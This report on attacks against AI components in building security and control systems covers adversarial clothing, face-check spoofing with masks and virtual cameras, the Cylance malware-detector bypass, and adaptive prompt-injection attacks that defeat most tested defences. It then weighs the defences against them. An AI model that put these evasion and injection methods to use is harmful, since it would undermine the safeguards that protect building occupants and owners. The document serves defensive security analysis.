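A reporter for the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* had more success with clothing that anyone can buy. She set up an Imou consumer security camera to send a phone notification whenever it detected a person, then walked past it in ordinary clothes and then in each product. The camera sent no notification for any of the four Yelo Pomelo products or any of the AntiAI Clothing garments.

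The same garments failed against a different kind of model, a program that estimates the positions of a person's limbs. The reporter used it with a webcam, and it still detected her. Glasses designed to defeat face recognition stopped her iPhone from recognising her, but the Imou camera still reported a person.

Her test shows that cheap clothing may defeat a camera in use even if the wearer knows nothing about the model, but it does not establish how reliably. The review does not give the number of walks for each garment, and a missing notification could have had another cause, such as a delay between alerts. She could have checked for other causes by walking past again in ordinary clothes after each garment, and in an equally bright shirt with no computed pattern.

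In September 2026 the reporter Jason Koebler watched the artist Simon Weckert demonstrate a shirt with blurred green and pink shapes. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes standing in front of a camera that drew a box labelled "PERSON" around him. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of his body, came back when he took it away, and disappeared again when he put it back.

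Because the change was repeated, it was unlikely to be due to chance. But Koebler held the shirt up, so it was flatter than it would be on a moving person, and Weckert had chosen both the camera and the model. The model was a version of YOLO, the family of detectors that researchers attack most often. Weckert made the shirt in response to police cameras at a Berlin underground station. The police have not said which model those cameras use, so he does not claim that the shirt works on them. He expects to design a new pattern for every new version of YOLO.

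The security writer Bruce Schneier worries that such clothing is mostly security theatre. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), he argues that there is no reason to trust it without serious testing, and that a software update could stop even a tested design from working. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) had already reported that clothing experiments rarely varied the wearers' height and weight or the way they wore the clothes.

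### Masks, photographs and false video

Face checks have a clearer record of real misuse. In Wenzhou, in eastern China, local government employees wore printed masks of absent colleagues' faces to clock in for them, according to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025). The attendance system accepted the masks, but ordinary surveillance cameras recorded the employees wearing them.

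Consumer associations in Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei tested 30 models of smart lock on sale and opened three face recognition locks with photographs, according to the OECD's *Smart Locks' Facial Recognition Vulnerabilities Exposed in China* (2026). The failure rate among face recognition locks may be higher than three in 30, because some of the models may use cards or codes instead. The testers also found cards that were easy to copy and locks that sent data without encryption.

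In the most expensive known case, two people set up a shell company and sent false invoices through a Chinese local government's tax system. They began in 2018 and collected $77 million, according to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities. The case is also listed in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

The tax system used face recognition to verify its users. According to the ATLAS record, the attackers bought photographs of faces and turned them into videos. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the record, explains that they then used a virtual camera app, which supplies a prepared video to other software as if it came from the phone's camera. The recognition service may have correctly matched the face in the video even though that person was not present.

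AVID labels the fraud an "adversarial example", although the attackers did not need to compute a pattern or know anything about the model's weights. Counting cases by that label would overstate the use of computed attacks.

The fraud would be harder to repeat at the staff door. The tax office's users supplied their own phones, so the attackers controlled the camera without breaking into anything. The reader at the door belongs to the building, so substituting a video there would require a conventional intrusion or physical tampering with the reader. A building is more exposed if new employees enrol from home by phone, because someone with a virtual camera could register a false face once and then use the door normally.

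Virtual cameras remain a problem for remote identity checks. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes an attack by the biometrics company iProov's red team, a group that attacks systems with permission. The team used a virtual camera and widely available software for swapping faces in video to pass an identity check under a false name. The attack took place in a test environment, so it is evidence that the method can work but not that criminals have used it.

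MITRE's red team used a physical object to make a commercial face identification service return a wrong answer that the team had chosen. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* notes that the team also used ordinary intrusion techniques in the attack, including finding valid accounts.

### A malware detector that trusted a game

In 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, of the Australian company Skylight Cyber, defeated Cylance Protect, a commercial security product that uses a learned model to decide whether a file is malicious. They did this by analysing the software to find out what the model had learned. It relied heavily on strings, the readable pieces of text inside a file, and had a strong bias in favour of one online game.

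Researchers got malicious files past Cylance's AI antimalware by copying strings from a game and adding them to the end of the files, leaving the malicious code unchanged. The extra text changed the model's score enough for the files to pass as safe. This worked for all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and for close to 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

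This was an evasion attack, since the researchers did not touch the training data. But the weakness came from training, where the model had learned to treat text from the game as a sign of safety, a rule no programmer had written. One list of strings worked on hundreds of unrelated files. In a press report collected by the AI Incident Database, Ashkenazy said that, as far as he knew, it was the first proven attack of this breadth on a security company's machine learning.

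In response, Cylance changed its software to detect tampering with the inputs, adjusted the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, expected the changes to stop the published strings and make similar ones harder to find. It did not expect an easy solution to the underlying weakness, which it considered common to many learning algorithms.

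Skylight Cyber published its report without warning Cylance first. Loeb (2019) criticises this in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* because researchers normally give a vendor time to respond. ATLAS classes the bypass as an exercise, according to PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, so it is not a record of criminal use.

The case is weak evidence about attacks on cameras, because a file reaches the detector exactly as the attacker wrote it, while a pattern on a shirt does not reach a camera unchanged. It is more relevant to the workstation that runs the office's cooling plant. If that computer relies on a learned malware detector, an intruder could fool the detector and install the program that takes over the controllers.

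### How much the attackers knew

The cases differ sharply in how much the attacker had to know about the model.

| Case | What the attacker used | Knowledge of the model | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax office | Video through a virtual camera | None needed | Fraud |
| Wenzhou attendance system | Printed masks | None needed | Misuse by staff |
| iProov test | Face-swapped video through a virtual camera | None needed | Authorised test |
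| Cylance | Text added to files | Detailed analysis of the software and model | Research |
| noRecognition car | Computed pattern | The camera's model file | Demonstration |

In the two cases of real misuse, the attackers did not have to study the model. The attacks that did require studying it came from people who wanted to publish or demonstrate the result. Five cases cannot establish a general rule, particularly as criminals, unlike researchers, usually don't describe their methods. But these cases fit an argument that some people in the security industry have made for years.

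### Why real attackers may not compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues wrote in their 2022 paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that researchers had published many powerful computed attacks, while the available evidence showed real attackers using simple tactics against systems that contain models. In one of their case studies, criminals used tricks such as blurring or cropping a logo to try to get fake login pages past a commercial detector that compares pages with those of well-known companies.

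On this view, an attacker wants money or access and uses the cheapest method that works. The model is also only one part of a defended system, so a computed attack that fools it may still be stopped by a password or a human reviewer. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore asked researchers to consider what an attack would cost in practice, as well as whether it is possible. The blog post *AI/ML Security Is Broken Without Realistic Adversarial Testing* similarly warns that tests can mislead if they ignore how adversaries behave.

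The phishing evidence covers only pages that somebody eventually recognised as fake, and a better-disguised page is less likely to be among them. The paper's title is no longer true of everyone outside a university. Weckert, who is an artist and not a burglar, says that he used gradients to design his shirt, so the skill is clearly within reach of people outside the research community.

Computed attacks may also be getting easier to make. Swearingen worked from home and used AI to build his model, generate the patterns and judge which ones worked best. If the work becomes easy enough, its difficulty will explain less of the difference between the attacks seen in research and those seen in crime. An intruder would still have to print and wear the pattern, and it might not work on the camera.

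### The RAND test with a jeep

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, tested the cost argument as it applies to military surveillance. They attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the three detection models.

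When the researchers added the patches digitally, the detection rate fell almost to zero for all three models. Printed patches were much less effective, interfering with detection at lower heights but not above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. In the published examples, models still split the Jeep into two objects at 100 feet. The same error at the loading bay would still raise an alarm, because the system would detect the intruder twice.

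The attacker's knowledge of the model mattered less than the distance. In a separate digital test on small pictures, a simple classifier was right 73 per cent of the time without an attack. Its accuracy fell to 8 per cent when the attacker knew the model completely, and to 18 per cent when the attacker had to guess its design and collect new training data. Fooling this classifier was much easier than hiding a vehicle, but the result suggests that secrecy alone gives a model limited protection.

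Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply, because there are often cheaper and more effective methods. They also calculated that, at 30 frames a second, a patch that worked in 99 per cent of frames would still let the model identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds.

Some of their reasons for doubt do not apply to an office. A loading-bay camera is usually closer than 30 metres. It also never moves, so an intruder can study its angle in advance, whereas a drone operator can choose a new angle or height. But an office intruder probably has even more alternatives to a computed pattern than an army does, such as following an employee through the door, borrowing a card, or waiting until a delivery driver leaves the shutter open.

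The face reader may also have conventional flaws. Trend Micro's *Exploitable Flaws Found in Facial Recognition Devices* examined four models of access device and showed how attackers could misuse them. An attacker who can add a name to the staff list or unlock the door remotely does not need to spend weeks making patterned glasses to fool the face reader.

### What practitioners report

Researchers can survey practitioners to look for attacks that never reached the news. In 2020, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Most said they lacked the tools to protect their learning systems, and poisoning was the attack they most often named as a serious threat. The answers show how prepared and how worried the interviewees were, but worry is a poor guide to how often attacks happen.

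In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues later asked 139 practitioners about attacks as well as concerns, because researchers knew little about how often people attack models in real use. Some respondents reported attacks. A follow-up survey of 271 practitioners in 2024 compared the assumptions of research papers with how companies use AI. It found that each of the main kinds of attack could apply in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has more information than an outsider would have.

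HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems and benefits if customers consider the danger large, reported much higher numbers in a 2025 survey. It found that 74 per cent of the organisations surveyed definitely knew of an AI breach in the previous year. The term "AI breach" is broad enough to include malicious code in a downloaded model file, which is a conventional attack. The survey also found that 45 per cent had kept quiet about an AI incident for fear of damage to their reputation, so the public record may be incomplete.

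None of these surveys focused on building security, so they provide little evidence about the loading-bay camera or the face reader. A more basic weakness is that practitioners can report only the attacks that somebody noticed.

### Attacks that leave no entry

The small number of recorded cases could therefore mean that attackers rarely target models, or that they often succeed undetected. Both could be partly true. A mask is cheap and may also leave a normal entry in the log, as it did in Wenzhou, where the evidence came from other cameras.

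The second explanation is strongest for a camera that saves pictures only after a detection. If Swearingen is right about the 75 per cent threshold, a car that evades a Flock camera leaves no photograph to review. Zhang and colleagues write that the time it takes to discover an attack on a model "depends on luck and spot check frequency", unless a statistical alert reveals it. A vendor can often send out a software fix within hours, but only after somebody notices the problem.

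For computed patterns, the first explanation looks stronger. A burglary leaves property missing, and an investigator reviewing continuous footage would probably notice someone in a garish patterned suit. The tax fraud and the Wenzhou masks became public even though the face checks had accepted them. If burglars often wore computed patterns, some cases should have become public too. This reasoning is much weaker for intruders who take nothing, such as someone who enters an office to read documents, because such a visit is far easier to overlook than thawed food in some of 700 French supermarkets.

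### Evidence that would separate the explanations

An owner could compare the model's decisions with a record that does not depend on the model. At the staff door, reviewers could watch continuous video of a random sample of entries and check each person against the name in the log. They should find very few false entries if attackers mostly use other routes, and more if evasions are common but unseen.

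The sample would have to be large. If the 200 employees each enter twice a day, they make about 100,000 entries in a working year. If reviewers check 3,000 of these and find no impostor, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (at 95 per cent confidence), or 100 false entries a year. Random checks can therefore rule out frequent evasion, but they cannot rule out a single intrusion, which may be what an owner fears most.

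Investigators could work more efficiently by starting with known thefts. For each theft from a building with a learned detector, they could check whether the continuous footage shows the intruder, whether the model raised an alarm and what the intruder was wearing. A missed intruder in dark clothes on a rainy night would suggest an ordinary error. It would be much better evidence of a computed attack if missed intruders in several burglaries wore the same unusual printed pattern. Police could also record whether burglars they arrest own such clothing, since it has no obvious use in an ordinary break-in.

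Owners also need to know how often their staff would notice an evasion. They could hire testers to try masks, photographs and patterned clothing without warning the guards. If the guards noticed one attempt in ten, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of missing all of 28 real attempts. If they noticed nine in ten, a year without a report would be fairly reassuring.

If attackers avoid models because controllers and badges are easier targets, attacks on models should become more common after building owners secure those targets. Researchers could also test this, but they would have to check footage the same way before and after the change, since a better search would also find more attacks.

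## Tests of defences against both kinds of attack

In August 2026 NIST published a quick-start sheet of security steps for owners of building automation systems who have little money or staff. SamSearch's *NIST Issues Essential OT Cybersecurity Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* lists the sheet's main subjects as passwords, multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone), network separation, patching and incident response. These measures make conventional intrusion harder but do almost nothing against evasion.

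### Why the standard measures leave evasion untouched

*Tips & Tactics Control System Cybersecurity*, an older NIST sheet for all kinds of control systems, describes similar measures in more detail. Suppose the office's owner follows this advice, and a stranger in an adversarial shirt then walks up to the loading bay.

- **Passwords and multifactor authentication** keep out an intruder who has guessed or stolen a password. The stranger does not log in to anything.
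- **Network separation** puts the controllers on their own network and allows only chosen connections into it. An intruder who has infected an office laptop can no longer send commands to the cooling plant. The shirt's pattern reaches the camera as light through the lens.
- **Patching** removes known software flaws. The camera's model can miss a person even if the software around it has none.
- **Application control** lets a computer run only approved programs, which stops much of an intruder's malware. The model that misses the stranger is an approved program.
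- **Monitoring and recovery** can reveal a command from an unfamiliar address and restore the settings it changed. The camera's network traffic looks normal when it misses somebody, and restoring its backup brings back the same model.

CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)* match each measure to the attack techniques it should stop. For example, changing default passwords is meant to stop attackers from using default accounts to get into a network or move through it.

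The evidence that these measures work comes mostly from incidents. In 2016, a flood of internet traffic made the heating controls of two Finnish apartment buildings reboot repeatedly until they stopped working. Disconnecting the system from the internet solved the problem in about an hour (McGowan, 2019, *Building Automation Systems*). In 2026, attackers reached hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should not have been online, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other equipment (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*). To estimate how much each measure helps, researchers would also need to know how many systems with the same weaknesses escaped attack.

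Building controls take longer to patch than office networks. WBDG, an online guide to building design, warns that automated patching and scanning can make the controls fail. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) argues that owners who cannot install an update within three days should focus on reducing internet exposure, which they can do immediately. The French supermarket owners reduced theirs by disconnecting their panels after the October attack.

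Authenticated protocols such as KNX Secure protect the messages between devices. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists insecure protocols among the common routes into control systems. KNX Secure would probably have stopped the false temperatures that Cash and colleagues inserted between a sensor and its controller, because the controller could have detected that the readings had been altered in transit. But it would not stop an attacker who warmed the sensor with a lamp, because the sensor would send the misleading temperature in a valid message.

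### Eight defences compared

The table compares these measures with defences for learned components. Adversarial training trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Adversarial patch detection searches a picture for a suspicious pattern before the model's answer is trusted. The corresponding defence against prompt injection is a filter that looks for suspicious text. Some entries are based on experiments, but others, particularly those for poisoning, are based only on how the defence works.

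| Defence | Intrusion | Evasion | Poisoning | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Removes known flaws | No effect | Helps protect training servers | No effect on the model |
| Network separation | Blocks many routes to controllers | Blocks false readings sent from other networks, but not patterns | Blocks some tampering with live data | Limits what the assistant can reach |
| BACnet/SC and KNX Secure | Reject unknown senders and altered messages | No effect on what a sensor sees | Protect readings in transit only | No effect, as the assistant is a trusted sender |
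| Adversarial training | No effect | Partial, for the kinds of change used in training | Not designed for it | Weak against attackers who adapt |
| Detection of patches | No effect | Partial, and weaker against attackers who adapt | May reveal a visible trigger | Text filters stop simple attacks |
| Second sensor of another type | May reveal false readings | Strong unless one attack fools both | Helps if the attacker poisoned only one model | Helps only if an action depends on the sensor |
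| Human confirmation | Helps only if the controller requires it | Helps if the person sees the scene | Helps if the person notices the error | Stops actions the person rejects |
| Fixed limits in the controller | Reduce physical damage | Reduce damage from some false readings | Reduce damage from wrong commands | Reduce physical damage |

No defence in the table stops all four kinds of attack. Fixed limits come closest to helping in every case, but they do little at the staff door, because opening the lock for five seconds is a normal command.

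### Training on attacks and the cost in accuracy

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout its training. For each picture x with correct answer y, an algorithm searches for the most harmful change d, with no pixel changing by more than e. The developer then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error on the altered picture:

choose θ to minimise the average of [the largest error(θ, x + d, y) over all permitted d]

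The most harmful change to a picture depends on the model's current weights, so the search for it has to start again each time training adjusts them. If the search takes ten gradient steps for every picture, training needs roughly 11 times as much computation.

Madry and colleagues tested adversarial training in the influential 2018 paper *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary network classified 95.2 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 3.5 per cent under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.8 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 87.3 per cent.

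A simplified person detector shows why the two can conflict. Suppose a person's outline gives the right answer for 95 per cent of pictures, and small changes to a picture cannot alter the outline. The pictures also contain thousands of faint cues, such as slight differences in texture. Together these cues almost always give the right answer, but an attacker can reverse them all with small changes.

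A detector that uses the faint cues might be 99 per cent accurate on ordinary pictures. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in a model of this kind, such a detector can be right under attack at most this often:

0.95 / 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.19, or 19 per cent

After the attack, a picture of a person combines the person's outline with the faint cues of an empty loading bay. A few ordinary pictures of an empty bay also have those cues and a person-like outline, perhaps because of a coat on a hook. To reach 99 per cent accuracy, the detector must classify most of those ordinary pictures as empty, so it also misses most of the people in attacked pictures. A detector that used only the outline would be 95 per cent accurate with or without the attack.

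Real pictures do not divide so neatly into strong and faint cues, and larger models and training sets have reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. In 2024, a model by Bartoldson and colleagues correctly classified about 94 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 74 per cent of attacked ones. Those attacks made only small changes, whereas a patterned shirt changes part of the picture drastically, so a vendor would have to train on such patterns separately.

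Adversarial training has given less protection to language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested Meta SecAlign, a 2025 model trained to resist prompt injection. A standard collection of attacks had succeeded 2 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 96 per cent when the researchers searched for attacks that worked on this particular model. They explain that training on a fixed set of attacks had already failed for vision models. Generating new attacks during training, as Madry and colleagues did, gave meaningful protection, but only against the kinds of attack included.

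### An attacker who knows the defence

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including Meta SecAlign. Some repeated the user's request or marked which text to trust, some trained the model on attacks, some added a filter, and others used a test kept secret from the attacker. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

The researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly proposed text, observed how the protected model responded, and varied the most promising attempts. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to defeat the defences by hand.

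Adapting the attacks raised their success rate above 90 per cent against most defences. Two defences that emphasised the user's request had limited the success rate of standard attacks to as little as 1 per cent, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Successful texts often presented the unwanted action as a necessary step in the user's task, so emphasising that task did not help. Three of the four filters failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth 71 per cent of the time.

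Secrecy gave little protection to a defence called MELON, which runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. The search defeated MELON 76 per cent of the time without being tailored to it, and 95 per cent of the time when the researchers used full knowledge of how it worked.

An outsider who emails the office assistant would probably do worse than these figures suggest. Nasr and colleagues allowed a large amount of computing and gave their search a confidence score after each attempt against the filters. They wanted to know whether an attacker could defeat each defence, not how much effort it would take. They acknowledge that a filter that stops common attacks can still be useful, but its score on those attacks is weak evidence of how well it would stop a determined attacker.

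Vision researchers had the same experience several years earlier. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine newly published defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. The researchers completely defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh.

Such a defence can mislead its developer because it can stop an attack program from finding a weakness while leaving the weakness in place. For example, a camera might round every brightness to the nearest 0.1, so that a pixel of 0.52 becomes 0.5. Making the pixel very slightly brighter does not change the recorded value, so the calculated gradient is zero and an ordinary attack program stops. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating which way to change the pixel. Raising the pixel by 0.06, to 0.58, then makes the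 camera record 0.6.

Defences against printed patches have a similar weakness. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), Zheng and colleagues compared 11 of them and found that attacks adapted to a defence could substantially bypass it, although some defences held up better than others. An attacker can design one pattern to lower both the detector's confidence that a person is present and the defence's confidence that a patch is present. Having to fool the defence as well restricts the design, so a patch defence may still make an attack harder.

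A fair test must also check that the protected system remains useful. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some made the assistant up to three times as expensive to run, or made it refuse complicated tasks. Many had looked good in earlier tests because they ignored outside text, which those tests seldom required the assistant to act on.

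The office assistant has to act on some emailed requests, because tenants write to say that their rooms are too cold. A defence that ignored them all would block the attacker but also the tenants' complaints. The test should therefore include genuine complaints and measure how many the assistant handles correctly.

### Guarantees for limited kinds of attack

Certified robustness replaces a test with a mathematical guarantee that a model's answer for a particular picture will stay the same under every change of a stated kind and size, including changes made by attacks that nobody has invented yet.

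In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, published in 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter obtained such guarantees with the kind of random noise that Goldwasser and colleagues later suggested as a defence against backdoors. The system gives the answer that the model chooses most often for many noisy copies of a picture. If the model chooses this answer for a share p of all possible noisy copies, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

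R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that has a share p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. The system estimates p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

Suppose the loading-bay camera uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and detects a person in 84 per cent of the noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, so R is about 0.5. In a picture of 10,000 pixels, an R of 0.5 covers a change of up to 0.005 to every pixel. The almost invisible attack on the linear detector changed every pixel by 0.02, so its size is 2.0, four times the guaranteed limit. The visible pattern that changed 400 pixels by 0.5 has a size of 10, 20 times the limit.

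More noise can extend the guarantee, but it lowers accuracy when there is no attack. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct answer for 49 per cent of the pictures against changes of up to 0.5. Without an attack, the same model classified 67 per cent correctly, compared with about 76 per cent for an ordinary network of that design.

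Other guarantees suit printed patterns better. *PatchCleanser*, published by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal in 2022, covers different parts of a picture in turn so that at least one cover hides the whole patch. It guaranteed correct answers for 62.1 per cent of ImageNet pictures against one square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture. At the loading bay, such a patch would cover 200 pixels, half as many as the pattern above. A shirt close to the camera could easily exceed this limit. The results are also for naming the main object in a picture, not finding every person in it.

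Developers can also guarantee that a limited amount of poisoning won't change a system's answer. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi divide the training data into groups and train one model on each. A poisoned picture goes into only one group, so it can change at most one model's vote. If 60 of 100 models vote for one answer and 40 for another, nine added pictures cannot reverse the result. But Wenger and colleagues used at least 75 poisoned pictures for their sunglasses backdoor, which is more than this guarantee covers. Each model also learns less because it sees only a hundredth of the data.

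For the assistant, a program can enforce limits that the language model only tends to follow. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that does this. One model plans the actions from the user's request alone. Another reads outside text but cannot use any tools, and an ordinary program checks where each piece of information came from before it allows an action. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected assistant.

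An email cannot add a step to such a plan, but if the manager asks the assistant to set the temperature that a tenant requests, the tenant can still request 35 °C. The guarantee covers where the command came from and which rules it must satisfy, so somebody has to choose a sensible temperature range.

### Two sensors and one attack

A radar beside the loading-bay camera could detect an intruder whose shirt fools the camera, because radar measures reflected radio waves and does not react to printed colours. Suppose the camera misses 60 per cent of attackers, the radar misses 5 per cent, and either sensor can raise the alarm. If their errors are independent, the share that both miss is:

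0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, or 3 per cent

Errors are independent if knowing that the camera has missed someone does not change the chance that the radar misses them too. The general formula does not assume this:

share missed by both = share missed by the camera × share of those people also missed by the radar

Of 100 attackers, the camera misses 60 and the radar misses five. If the camera also misses all five that the radar misses, perhaps because those people crawled in behind a delivery trolley, 5 per cent of attackers get past both sensors. This share cannot be higher while the radar's overall miss rate stays at 5 per cent.

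An attack aimed at both sensors can also raise the radar's miss rate above the one measured against attackers who were trying to fool only the camera. Suppose attackers choose a disguise and a route that still fool the camera 60 per cent of the time but make the radar miss half of the people the camera misses. Both sensors then miss 0.60 × 0.50, or 30 per cent, of the attackers, ten times the original estimate.

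Researchers have shown that one attack can fool two kinds of sensor. Long and colleagues designed their heated T-shirt to fool both visible-light and infrared cameras. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues computed shapes for roadside objects that fooled both a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. They reported success rates above 90 per cent against self-driving systems that combine the two. Neither experiment tested a camera and a radar at a loading bay, so the 30 per cent above is only an illustration.

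The alarm rule matters as much as the choice of sensors. An installer troubled by false alarms might set the alarm to sound only when the camera and radar both detect someone. If the sensors' errors are independent, both will detect only 0.40 × 0.95, or 38 per cent, of attackers, so the system will miss 62 per cent, which is more than the camera alone would miss. If either sensor can raise the alarm, the guard has to deal with false alarms from both.

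A second sensor is a better defence if it measures something the intruder cannot easily avoid changing. A contact on the shutter, for example, detects that the shutter has opened, whatever the intruder is wearing. An attacker could fool a simple contact with a magnet, but would have to prepare that attack separately and get close enough to use it.

### Human confirmation and fixed limits

The assistant could ask the facilities manager to confirm each unusual change. This would stop an injected command if the manager noticed and refused it, but Wang and colleagues point out that waiting for a person slows the assistant down. The manager may also stop reading the requests carefully. If the assistant asks 20 times a day and an attacker plants one request a month, the manager sees several hundred legitimate requests for every false one.

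A useful confirmation message shows the exact command and where the request came from, such as "Set third floor to 28 °C, requested in an email from an unknown sender". An ordinary program should produce the message from the command. If the language model writes it, the injected text may also influence the wording, and the manager may approve something different from what the controller receives.

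Fixed limits work without anyone monitoring them. A cooling controller that accepts only set points between 20 and 26 °C will reject 35 °C, whether it comes from an assistant that has followed a malicious email or from an intruder with a stolen password. The manufacturer or installer has to keep these limits outside the ordinary settings, because otherwise an intruder who could change the set point might change the limits first.

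Some controllers have a physical key switch, which NIST advises owners to leave in the "Run" position except while somebody is programming the controller. Where the switch blocks remote programming, an intruder would have to go to the controller to change its program, but could still use its normal commands.

Set-point limits alone do not protect against false readings like those Cash and colleagues used, which left the set point unchanged. The controller therefore also needs a limit on how long it can run at full power, or a separate thermostat that stops the cooling when the room becomes too cold. Even then, an attacker can waste energy within the limits, as happened in the BIoTA and SHATTER simulations.

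### Repairing software and retraining models

An engineer can often test whether an update has repaired a software flaw. If a controller accepts a login with an empty password, the engineer can install the update and check that the controller now refuses one. The vendor can also examine the line of code that caused the flaw. In August 2026, CISA published an advisory about the widely used Metasys building platform, and Security Arsenal's *CISA ICSA-26-225-14* (2026) describes the problem as a real defect that owners can patch. An update may be incomplete or introduce a new flaw, but engineers can locate the original fault and repeat the test for it.

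Because no single line of code makes a vision model miss people wearing a particular shirt, the vendor might add 1,000 pictures of people wearing it to the training data and retrain the model. If the new version detects the wearer in all 300 fresh test pictures, the true miss rate for similar pictures could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This limit does not apply to a new pattern that an attacker computes against the retrained model.

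Retraining can also create errors on other pictures, because it changes weights that the model uses for every picture. Suppose the old version missed 20 of 1,000 people in ordinary clothes and the new one misses 15. The new version looks better overall, but eight of its 15 misses might be people whom the old version detected. The vendor can find such cases by comparing the two versions' results on each picture, and should also test every later version against earlier attacks.

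The owner can at least control when these changes arrive. A signed model file shows which version the vendor approved, and a fixed reference period helps an engineer judge a retrained anomaly detector on the cooling plant. The owner could also run the new version beside the old one for a few weeks and examine where their outputs differ before letting the new one control an alarm or a door.

### Official advice and law

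Security agencies now treat learned components as a separate source of risk in control systems. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries. Operational technology is equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, so the term includes building controls. The guidance has four principles:

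- understand the risks of AI and train staff to deal with them;
- consider whether a particular use of AI in the control system is justified;
- set up rules for managing and testing the models;
- build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

The guidance warns of risks including models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes. At the office, the last principle would support requiring confirmation for unusual commands and using controllers that keep safe limits when the assistant fails. Owners don't have to follow the guidance.

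Advice on defending against conventional intrusion is also becoming more specific to buildings. In September 2026, NIST released a draft revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026). The draft covers building automation in more detail and adds advice on zero trust, the principle that a system should check each request even if it comes from inside the network. The comment period ended on 30 November. Greig reports that an industry coalition wants CISA to make basic security measures mandatory for US federal agencies, which use more than 8,000 buildings.

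Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and inputs designed to make a model err. Under the article, backup or fail-safe plans can contribute to robustness, and providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions.

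These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, from July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

Even then, much of the equipment in the example office may fall outside Article 15. The Act excludes systems that only confirm a person's identity for access to premises, and the face reader at the staff door is probably one of these. The loading-bay camera detects people without identifying them, and an office cooling plant is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. Article 15 would be much more likely to apply to a camera that compared passers-by with a watchlist.

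For systems that do qualify, Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and no minimum attacker strength for tests. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. If those methods use only a fixed collection of known attacks, a vendor could pass with a defence like those Nasr and colleagues defeated.
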